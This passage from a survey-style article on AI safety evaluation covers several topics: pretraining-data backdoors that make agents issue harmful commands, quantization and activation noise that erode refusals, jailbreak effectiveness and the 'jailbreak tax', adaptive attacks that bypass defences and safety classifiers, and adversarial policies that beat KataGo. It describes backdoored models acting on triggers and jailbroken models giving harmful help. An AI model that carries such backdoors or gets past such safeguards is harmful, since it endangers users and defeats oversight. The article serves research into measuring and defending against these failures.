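The gibberish experiments correctly showed that the effects of a small amount of poisoned pretraining data can survive safety training while the model otherwise behaves normally. But their results were a poor basis for predicting how much poisoned data a harmful backdoor needs or which models are most at risk.

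The 250 documents that reliably caused gibberish contained about 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues trained their largest model on a similar amount of poison, about 500,000 tokens, using the rare trigger. The agent issued the harmful command on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. This comparison is rough, because Souly and colleagues measured gibberish before any post-training and Hu and colleagues trained only one model at this dose. But the 2024 experiments found a similar difference, with equal doses of poison causing gibberish on nearly every prompt but no measurable rise in harmful compliance.

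More worryingly, with the same amount of poison, the harmful action was seven times as common in a model of 4 billion parameters as in one of 0.6 billion. By contrast, gibberish was about equally easy to plant in models of 0.6 and 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models better retain rare associations through later training. Skill may also matter, because any model can produce gibberish, but the harmful action requires an agent to write a working command at the right moment. The prompt-leaking attack of 2024, which requires the model to copy a text accurately, also worked better on larger models.

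A researcher who tested only gibberish on a small model would therefore overestimate the immediate danger from that model and underestimate how quickly the danger grows with size. Underestimating that growth is the more serious mistake for frontier models, which are far larger than any in these experiments.

The attack's design also matters. When Hu and colleagues wrote their poison in the style of the 2024 study, their largest model issued the harmful command on only 3.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. The harmful backdoor in the 2024 study may therefore have failed because both the attack and the models were weak. That single negative result was too little evidence that safety training removes harmful backdoors.

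However, Hu and colleagues' harmful action resembles gibberish in that the command is always the same, so the model can memorise it. Complying with any harmful request would require composing a new answer each time, and they leave open whether an attacker could plant such flexible behaviour as durably in pretraining. Gibberish is still useful for studying how poison gets into a model, but a developer who wants to know whether a harmful backdoor would survive has to test a harmful one, preferably on models of several sizes.

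### Noise inside a working model

Unlike a poisoner, who chooses which behaviour to change, developers can damage a model without targeting any particular behaviour. Large models are expensive to run, so developers often simplify the models' calculations and accept small errors. If safety and capability were equally robust, these errors should degrade both at about the same rate.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten models with safety training in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*. They made the models' activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next, less exact. They then gave the models 520 harmful requests in plain words, with no jailbreak.

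They measured skill by perplexity, which is low when a model is good at predicting ordinary text. For a text of n tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

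One method saves time by treating the activations closest to zero as zero. These were the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Share of activations set to zero | Perplexity | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05 | 0.19% |
| 10% | 8.05 | 5.00% |
| 25% | 8.09 | 28.85% |
| 50% | 8.57 | 57.12% |
| 90% | 206.47 | 0.02% |

Safety failed before language ability did. At 25%, perplexity was only 0.5% worse, but the model answered more than a quarter of the harmful requests. At 90%, it could no longer write meaningful text, which this test counts as safe.

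The other methods separated the loss of safety from the loss of capability less clearly. Some approximations let a server run a model on encrypted text, keeping the user's words private. The mildest of the four tested raised perplexity by 40% and led the model to answer 21% of the harmful requests. The harshest made perplexity more than five times as high and led the model to answer 58%. A developer who checked perplexity would have noticed the damage in both cases.

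Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to all ten models and recorded the level at which each answered the most harmful requests.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity with noise | Harmful requests answered before | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7.84 | 7.91 | 1.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 5.74 | 5.81 | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6.13 | 6.40 | 34.6% | 73.2% |
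| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.05 | 14.79 | 0.2% | 69.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6.71 | 24.79 | 0.0% | 82.6% |

The first three models lost much of their safety but almost none of their ability to predict text, while the last two lost both. The paper's introduction says the rise to 69% in Llama-3.1 had almost no effect on utility, although the model's perplexity had nearly doubled by then. But harm peaked at that noise level, and harmful answers had begun to increase at lower levels, where perplexity was still nearly flat.

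Noise in the first few layers caused most of the damage. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat represented harmful requests as a distinct cluster in those layers. Noise scattered the cluster until it overlapped with harmless requests, which may be why the model stopped recognising the harmful ones. Random noise had a similar effect on the simulated car in the Run task, pushing it over its cost limit but reducing its reward by less than 2%.

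### Compressed models

Developers also shrink models through quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether developers could skip safety tests on a compressed model that still wrote well. He examined 45 compressed versions of six small models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters.

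In nine of the 45 versions, the share of harmful requests refused fell by at least 10 percentage points while writing quality stayed the same or improved. The table shows five of them. AWQ and GPTQ are common methods of compressing a model to 4 bits. BERTScore measures how close a model's text is in meaning to a reference answer.

| Model | Method | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
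|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine came from the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. GGUF, a third family of methods, did much less damage. At 4 bits or more, every GGUF version changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points, according to a language model that judged the replies. The compression method therefore matters more than the number of bits.

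Some of the smaller losses depend on how one counts refusals. A 3-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B is among the nine because its refusals fell by 13.6 points, but by the judge's count, no 3-bit version changed by more than 8.2 points. The largest losses appear with either way of counting, since the judge's count also fell by more than 50 points with both AWQ and GPTQ.

Safety and quality sometimes fell together, as in the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where an ordinary quality check would catch the problem. Kadadekar also compared each quality measure with each safety measure, 36 pairs in all. For every pair, the two measures tended to rise and fall together in some models and to move in opposite directions in others. A developer therefore could not use the relationship found in one model to estimate another model's safety from its quality score.

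Other findings on compression are also mixed. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantization and pruning (deleting some of a model's parameters) both weakened refusals, by amounts that varied with the model family. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier findings that compression can also make a model refuse more often, and that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserves or improves a model's trustworthiness.

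Compression can also damage safety behaviours other than refusal. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), compression to 3 bits made models give biased answers to 6% to 21% of the questions they had previously answered without bias. Perplexity rose by less than 11% in the most resilient model.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Perplexity and BERTScore are indirect measures of skill, because a model can write fluently and still get facts or arithmetic wrong. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on several harmless question-and-answer datasets, then tested it against three kinds of jailbreak and on benchmarks of general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

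| Fine-tuning data | Average jailbreak success | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 68.0% | 75.7% |
| General instructions | 20.4% | 67.9% | 75.9% |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% | 68.1% | 76.0% |
| Law | 21.7% | 68.1% | 76.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | 68.0% | 76.0% |

Accuracy barely changed, and jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often after every kind of fine-tuning, by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points. If each attack used 80 prompts, which is consistent with all the published rates, the largest average increase is seven more successes in 240 attempts, which could be chance. The training was also light, with only about 500 to 1,100 examples in three of the four sets.

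For comparison, when Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on harmful examples, jailbreak success rose to between 42% and 62%, while general knowledge fell by at most 1.5 points. Fine-tuning can therefore remove much of a model's safety with little effect on its skills, but the harmless data in this experiment did not come close to doing so.

### Is safety more fragile than skill?

In most of these experiments, refusals declined before the measured skill did, sometimes by a very large margin. Part of that gap comes from how the two are scored. Suppose compression changes 10% of a model's answers on a knowledge test, with 6% going from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 2 points because most of the changes cancel out. If compression also changes 10% of the model's decisions about harmful requests, and the model refused all of them before, its refusal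 rate falls by the full 10 points because no changes go the other way.

Such hidden changes do occur. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a finding by Dutta and colleagues that quantization switched 5% to 13.6% of answers between correct and incorrect even when overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. This effect could account for a 12-point loss of refusals, like Mistral 7B's, but not for losses of 55 to 68 points, so safety was more fragile than capability in at least some models.

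One explanation is that safety training changes very little. Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim of North Carolina State University propose that it mainly teaches a model to make a single choice, whether to fulfil a request or refuse it. An error that reverses this choice changes the whole reply. Knowledge of history or chemistry is presumably spread over many separate facts and steps, so a small error would make only some of the answers wrong.

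Researchers have had less success finding a fragile safety component inside the models. Kadadekar identified the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization disturbed these neurons 1.39 times as much as others, but it did so in both the versions that stayed safe and those that did not. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test on a model that had already lost half its parameters. Removing the 30 components that seemed most important for refusal left a refusal rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.6% after removing random ones.

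Another possible explanation is that damage tends to change the answers a model is unsure about, whether or not they involve safety. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* also cites work by Hua and colleagues on 50 quantized models, in which uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. If many refusals are close decisions, small errors will overturn them first, along with close decisions about dates or sums. Developers might then be able to make refusals more robust by training models to refuse more confidently. Zhang and colleagues report some success with this approach. They trained models to refuse while their activations were noisy, and these models kept more of their safety when the researchers later approximated the activations.

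## How incompetence is mistaken for safety

In the noise experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version that answered the fewest harmful requests was the one too damaged to write meaningful text. It would have earned much the same score by understanding every request and refusing it. Safety scores under attack usually combine two quantities in this way:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})$$

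The first factor is how often the system goes along with the harmful task, either willingly or because an attack induces it to. The second is how often it then performs the task well enough to cause the harm.

Suppose two models have the same harm rate for opposite reasons.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the harmful task | 10% | 80% |
| Succeeds when it attempts | 80% | 10% |
| Harm rate | 8% | 8% |
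| Harm rate if a jailbreak makes it attempt every time | 80% | 10% |
| Harm rate if an upgrade raises its success to 90% | 9% | 72% |

Suppose two models both score 8% on a benchmark of harmful tasks. Model A is skilled but rarely complies, so a good jailbreak would make it ten times as harmful. Model B usually complies but does harmful tasks badly, so a jailbreak would add little, but a more capable version would be dangerous. If the benchmark reports only the 8%, the two models look equally safe.

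### Weak agents and short runs

The second factor matters most for agents, which have to carry out a harmful task rather than describe it. The AgentDojo paper suggested that weaker agents often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection worked. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which measures how far agents will assist with illicit tasks, separates the two factors by splitting each task into phases. It records whether the agent refused, whether it completed the current phase and whether it completed them all. Only completing every phase counts as a jailbreak, so an agent that never refuses but gets stuck in the second phase has the same final score as one that refuses at once, though the record of phases shows the difference.

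A similar problem affects robots, because a run that ends early stops adding to the total safety cost. Fan and colleagues found that stronger attacks on the circling drone ended most of its runs early, but also raised the share of steps on which it broke the limit, from 9.2% with the smallest attack budget to 26.4% with the largest.

At the higher violation rate, a full 300-step run would have had a total cost of 79, but the average total cost peaked at 54.8, under a smaller attack budget. Someone who looked only at total cost would have concluded that the strongest attacks were less dangerous. Fan and colleagues therefore also report the violation rate per step and the share of runs that ended early.

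### One-letter answers to dangerous questions

An incompetent model can also look dangerous. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on harmless data and then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. Two of the datasets trained the models to answer with a single letter or with yes or no. Some of the models then answered the unsafe prompts the same way, which made no sense.

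Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these fragments unsafe. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the harmful share of replies appeared to rise from 27.0% to 48.7% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and from 6.8% to 35.8% for one with 8 billion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard mistook a lack of capability for a lack of safety. When they trained the smaller model on yes-or-no questions instead, the harmful share fell to 5.2%, but this shows an improvement in safety only if the model was still writing sensible replies.

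This fault can also make a defence look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning, lowered the smaller model's figure from 48.7% to between 4.5% and 5.8%. But it also made the replies more coherent, so some of the apparent gain in safety probably came from giving the judge readable text.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the replies alongside any safety score. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) adds a second judge, trained to decide whether a reply completes the harmful request. This is most useful when researchers alter a model's activations, because strong alterations can ruin its language before they meaningfully change its behaviour.

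Narrowly fine-tuned models may also be poor stand-ins for deployed ones. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions several times and found that the fine-tuned models often contradicted themselves, including on AI safety, while frontier models rarely did. A safety score from a model that gives incompatible answers may not apply to one that answers consistently.

### Answers that comply but are wrong

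Many early jailbreak papers counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success, without measuring whether the reply was useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce one attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, but the replies they got were mostly vague or incoherent.

They built StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 forbidden prompts, with a grader that takes both factors into account. A language model decides whether each reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

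$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A reply that complies and is rated 0.25 for specificity and 0.5 for convincingness scores 0.375. A refusal and complete nonsense both score 0.

To check the grader, five people rated 1,361 replies to prompts altered by 17 jailbreaks. A simple search for refusal phrases overestimated the harm by an average of 0.48 on the same scale, compared with 0.01 for the new grader. The phrase search also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search's ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the new grader's.

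Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks were damaging the models' abilities. They applied 37 jailbreaks to the forbidden prompts and gave the resulting prompts to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin would comply anyway, so any difference in the quality of its answers had to come from its capability. They also gave GPT-4o harmless general-knowledge questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at making other models comply tended to make the answers worse.

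An attacker who tried every jailbreak and kept the best result for each prompt would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the three safety-trained models tested, so low average scores did not mean that the models were safe.

Few graders know enough to tell whether convincing instructions for a weapon are correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to involve harmful subjects, so that the model's safety training caused it to refuse.

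The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

$$\text{JTax}=\frac{\text{BaseUtil}-\text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse. JailUtil, the second factor in the decomposition, is its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak.

Under attack, models lost as much as 92% of their normal accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. Under PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, it lost 91% of that accuracy, so it was right about 8% of the time when it answered. Other attacks barely reduced its accuracy, so learning to refuse had not damaged its ability to solve the problems. PAIR and a similar attack got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

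An attack's success rate did not clearly predict its tax. The tax is also harder to interpret when an attack rarely works. Several attacks got answers to fewer than half of the mathematics problems, and if the answered problems were the easier ones, the measured tax would be too low.

Oddly, PAIR was one of the most effective attacks by StrongREJECT's scoring. One possible reason is that StrongREJECT gives high scores to answers that sound right, while answers to mathematics problems are checked against a key. Another is that rewriting a problem can drop a number needed to solve it, whereas an open-ended request can still work when loosely paraphrased.

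### A shrinking tax on frontier models

The jailbreak tax gave developers some reassurance, because an attacker who got past the safeguards would be left with a worse model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on all five sets than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no jailbreak.

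The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protects with separate classifiers, this attack got between 92% and 100% of the harmful test prompts past the classifiers. An attacker could therefore evade the safeguards and still get good answers.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger models when they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study, 19 disguised the request, and more capable models are better at reading disguised text. If an attack loses part of the question, a more capable model cannot recover it.

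Jailbreaks still reduced performance, by an average across all the models of 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, they reduced performance by 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. The main results are also limited to one company's models and to harmless multiple-choice questions, which may be easier to answer under a jailbreak than a request for a full plan.

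Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. Anthropic has since released more capable models, and if the trend holds, jailbreaks will reduce their capability even less. A model's rate of success given an attempt tends to rise with each generation, so a low harm rate that depends on the model failing is unlikely to last.

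### Weak attacks that look like strong models

A model can also look safe because the attacker is incompetent. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that the text attacks of the time made Vicuna, an open chat model with some safety training, produce toxic text in at most 8% of cases. That low rate could have meant that the model was robust or that the attacks were poor.

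To test whether attacks find solutions that exist, researchers used brute force to build test cases on an older model, GPT-2, each with at least one known solution. The best attack solved 11.1% of them, or 30.6% when it could use ten times as much text. Because the attack failed on nearly nine in ten solvable cases without the extra text, its failure on Vicuna is very weak evidence that Vicuna has no weakness.

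Attacks through images supported this suspicion. They succeeded every time against open models that accept images, some of them built on Vicuna. One of these models gave poor advice on getting away with murder. Carlini and colleagues expected a more competent model to give more useful, and therefore more harmful, advice.

Researchers have made the same mistake when evaluating defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The 2026 tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same gap between fixed and adaptive injections.

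Even a strong attack gives a noisy score when it is tested on few prompts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that the usual sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers use as few as 40. If half of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. With 40 attacks, it widens to about 34% to 66%.

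Minor technical choices add further error. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one Llama model with several reasonable settings, changing details such as the message format and numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message. In another test, mishandling an invisible space character reduced the success rate by 28%. A researcher who missed a bug like this could easily conclude that the model was robust.

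The grading method also matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that methods using the same underlying language model differed substantially in how well they agreed with people. The best ones tended to break the judgement into parts, which helped them distinguish harmful answers that were useful from replies that only looked compliant.

### How hard the attacker had to work

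Success rates also leave out how much effort an attack takes. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) imagine asking two models for a defamatory article. One complies immediately and the other on the tenth attempt. If the test allows ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%.

They propose measuring the computation an attacker needs, much as security engineers rate a system by the work required to break it. Let λ be the number of steps the attacker may take, R̂(λ) the share of attacks that have succeeded by then, and C̄(λ) the average computation used so far. The computation needed to reach 50% risk is

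$$C_{@0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\left\{\bar{C}(\lambda):\hat{R}(\lambda)\ge 0.5\right\}$$

If the attack never reaches 50% within the allowed steps, the value is infinite. The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, with computation in trillions of operations.

| Parameters | Gradient search: success in 10 steps | Computation to 50% | Ready-made templates: success in 10 steps | Computation to 50% |
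|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 173.7 | 98% | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 399.7 | 94% | 22.8 |

The templates had almost the same success rate on all three models. But they needed 2.8 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest, and the gradient search needed 20 times as much.

Most of that twentyfold increase reflects the largest model's size rather than stronger refusals. That model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the search takes roughly 14 times as much compute, and the attacker needed perhaps one and a half times as many steps. Attackers still have to supply the extra compute, but reporting the number of steps as well would make clear where the increase comes from.

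The effort needed to break a model also depends on the attack. Additional safety training on Qwen3-4B raised the computation PAIR needed to reach 50% success from 31.3 to 44.8. The gradient search never reached 50% on the original model but reached it at 189.0 on the safety-trained version. The training helped against one attack and seemed to hurt against the other, which a single effort score would hide. A language model judged which attacks succeeded, so these figures include its mistakes.

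On newer models, much of the danger comes from the first few tries. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that more than half of one automated attacker's successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at its first step, and further steps added less and less. Attackers therefore don't always need much compute, and a high average amount of compute per success can hide many successes that took little.

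*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how developers could estimate risk from the effort that misuse requires. The estimate combines the number of times people try to misuse a system, how long they keep trying, their chance of success after a given time, and the expected damage from each success. Safeguards that only slow attackers down can still reduce the risk if many attackers give up before they succeed.

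### What an evaluation should report

The overall harm rate is still useful for estimating how often harm occurs under the tested conditions, but predicting how often it would occur with a better attack or a more capable model requires separate measurements.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Results without an attack | Run the same tasks and requests unaltered | Blaming the attack for ordinary failures |
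| Attempt rate | Count every reply or action that pursues the harmful task, however badly | Taking a clumsy system for a cautious one |
| Success given an attempt | Check answers or completed actions, and compare them with a version that does not refuse | Counting useless compliance as full harm |
| Coherence | Measure perplexity and have people read a sample of replies | Trusting a judge's verdict on nonsense |
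| Violations per step and early endings | Report both alongside total cost | Taking a shorter run for a safer one |
| Strength of the attack | Try it on cases with known solutions and adapt it to the defence | Taking a weak attack for a robust system |
| Attacker's effort | Report steps and computation for each attack | Treating cheap and expensive attacks as equal |
| Uncertainty | Give confidence intervals and compare more than one judge | Treating noise as a real difference |

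Some benchmarks already make part of this distinction. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tests each harmful request in its original form before applying a jailbreak to it. It also defines risk as the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity, which none of the rates in the table captures. A model that gives working instructions for a weapon in 8% of its replies poses a greater risk than one that gives insults in 8%, even though their harm rates are equal.

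## When a capability failure is itself a safety failure

A capability attack can also be a safety attack when a system causes harm by doing its job badly, like the delivery robot whose worst failure was a crash rather than a stall. Capability attacks may also matter for other systems, because they can expose weaknesses that ordinary testing misses. The best-known evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones.

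### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The more positions it searches before each move, the better it plays.

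The researchers trained an adversary, a program that could only place stones or pass, like any other player. In a method they call victim-play, it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began with random play and would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they moved it to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched more.

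The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. This adversary won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo without search. It won 97.3% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before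 it lost the ring.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to a Yonhap report carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix).

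### Three defences, all beaten

The ring attack is easy to explain to a novice, so a superhuman program should be able to learn to avoid it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of teaching programs to do so.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence, which was to start a small share of the program's practice games, from December 2022, from positions that people had chosen to illustrate the ring attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's own network processes the board in local patches, which might explain why it misjudges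 large rings.

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training, but every defended program lost to new ones.

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
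| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. Finding the attack took only about 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained ring attack won 81% of games when the defended program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. In the nine rounds of training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully.

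The newest KataGo version they attacked dates from May 2024, so these win rates may not apply to the stronger networks from March and April 2026 listed on KataGo's project page. In an August 2026 livestream reported by 凤凰网, the champion Ke Jie said people could still beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even with a nine-stone handicap. He described messy moves that slowly wear the program down, which resembles the adversaries' style, but this is a player's account and not a controlled test.

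### What a lost game is evidence of

Researchers at FAR.AI, the safety research organisation behind both studies, conclude that a system's average skill is a poor guide to its worst failures. They chose Go because it seemed a favourable setting for robustness. Go programs play far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the programs already train against an opponent that is trying to win. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work on defences, argues that if robustness is hard to achieve in Go, it is likely to be harder in more complicated real-world settings.

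The Go results are a counterexample to the idea that enough skill always removes catastrophic failures. The prediction about other systems is less certain. Go may be unusually hard to secure in one respect, because a program that practises only against itself rarely sees positions that neither side would normally create. KataGo's developer gives this explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings are rare in the program's practice games, and what it learns about other large groups of stones doesn't carry over to them well enough. A system with more varied training would have different gaps, and perhaps fewer.

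Other games provide some support. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), researchers trained one opponent against each of four strong Pokémon-playing agents, and each opponent won about 100% of its matches. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that opponents trained to exploit Street Fighter agents succeeded more than 90% of the time against agents trained with one common method. The agents in both studies were not far better than human players, so neither result tests whether great skill protects a system.

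One objection is that losing a board game harms nobody. Go has a winner and a loser but no separate measure of harm, so every legal move is equally safe and no attack could make KataGo do anything forbidden. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini accepts a similar point about image classifiers in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He shows a slightly altered picture of a cat that a model labels as guacamole, and says that this is not a real threat. He still thinks the example is important because it shows how easily someone can make a model fail in settings that do matter.

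Carlini's reply is sound but limited. The Go attacks are good evidence that a system can go through years of expert use with a serious flaw that nobody has noticed, but they don't show what the flaws in another system would make it do. A driving program with a similar gap in its training might stop for no reason, or it might fail to stop for a pedestrian.

Even the list of capability failures is incomplete. KataGo's developer expects any one adversary to find one or two flaws, more or less arbitrarily, and keep exploiting them without discovering the many others. This would explain why other versions of the ring attack still worked after each repair in the table.

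A capability attack can also lower a system's score without revealing a weakness. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studied a game in which two players can both earn rewards by collecting coins. An adversary trained only to minimise its partner's reward learned to collect no coins, and every partner scored zero, however good it was. When the researchers required the adversary to play in a way that would make sense with some possible partner, it exposed a real flaw. One agent earned 240 points with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with this adversary, because it assumed that the two players would always move around each other clockwise. This problem doesn't arise in Go, where an adversary that sabotages its own play loses.

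### Systems whose wrong answers are the hazard

The objection about board games has less force when a system's task is to keep people safe. A self-driving car relies on its perception system to detect what is on the road, so an attack that makes that system less accurate also makes the car less safe. Similarly, an attack that misleads a classifier used to screen for harmful content can let that content through.

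Accuracy alone still doesn't show how dangerous a system's mistakes are. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each give 100 wrong answers on 1,000 attacked images. One reports 95 pedestrians who aren't there and misses five who are, while the other reports five who aren't there and misses 95 who are. The first would make a car brake needlessly, which can cause a collision on a fast road, but the second would be much more likely to kill someone. A capability test is therefore a safety test for this kind of system only if it records which mistakes the attack caused.

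In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents write attacks on a robot's software while another agent writes defences, over eight generations. By the fifth and sixth generations, the attackers were starting to target the newest defence. The targets include a simulated car that has to drive 60 metres along a clear road and a simulated humanoid robot that has to walk three metres. The study traces each attack and defence to whether the mission succeeded. A humanoid can fail its mission by standing still or by falling over, but only the fall could injure a bystander.

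### When the failing model trains another model

Adam Gleave, who worked on both Go studies, makes the most ambitious case for treating capability failures as a safety problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) distinguishes between a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, which developers use to train or check it. A common helper is a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to score a chatbot's answers. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores.

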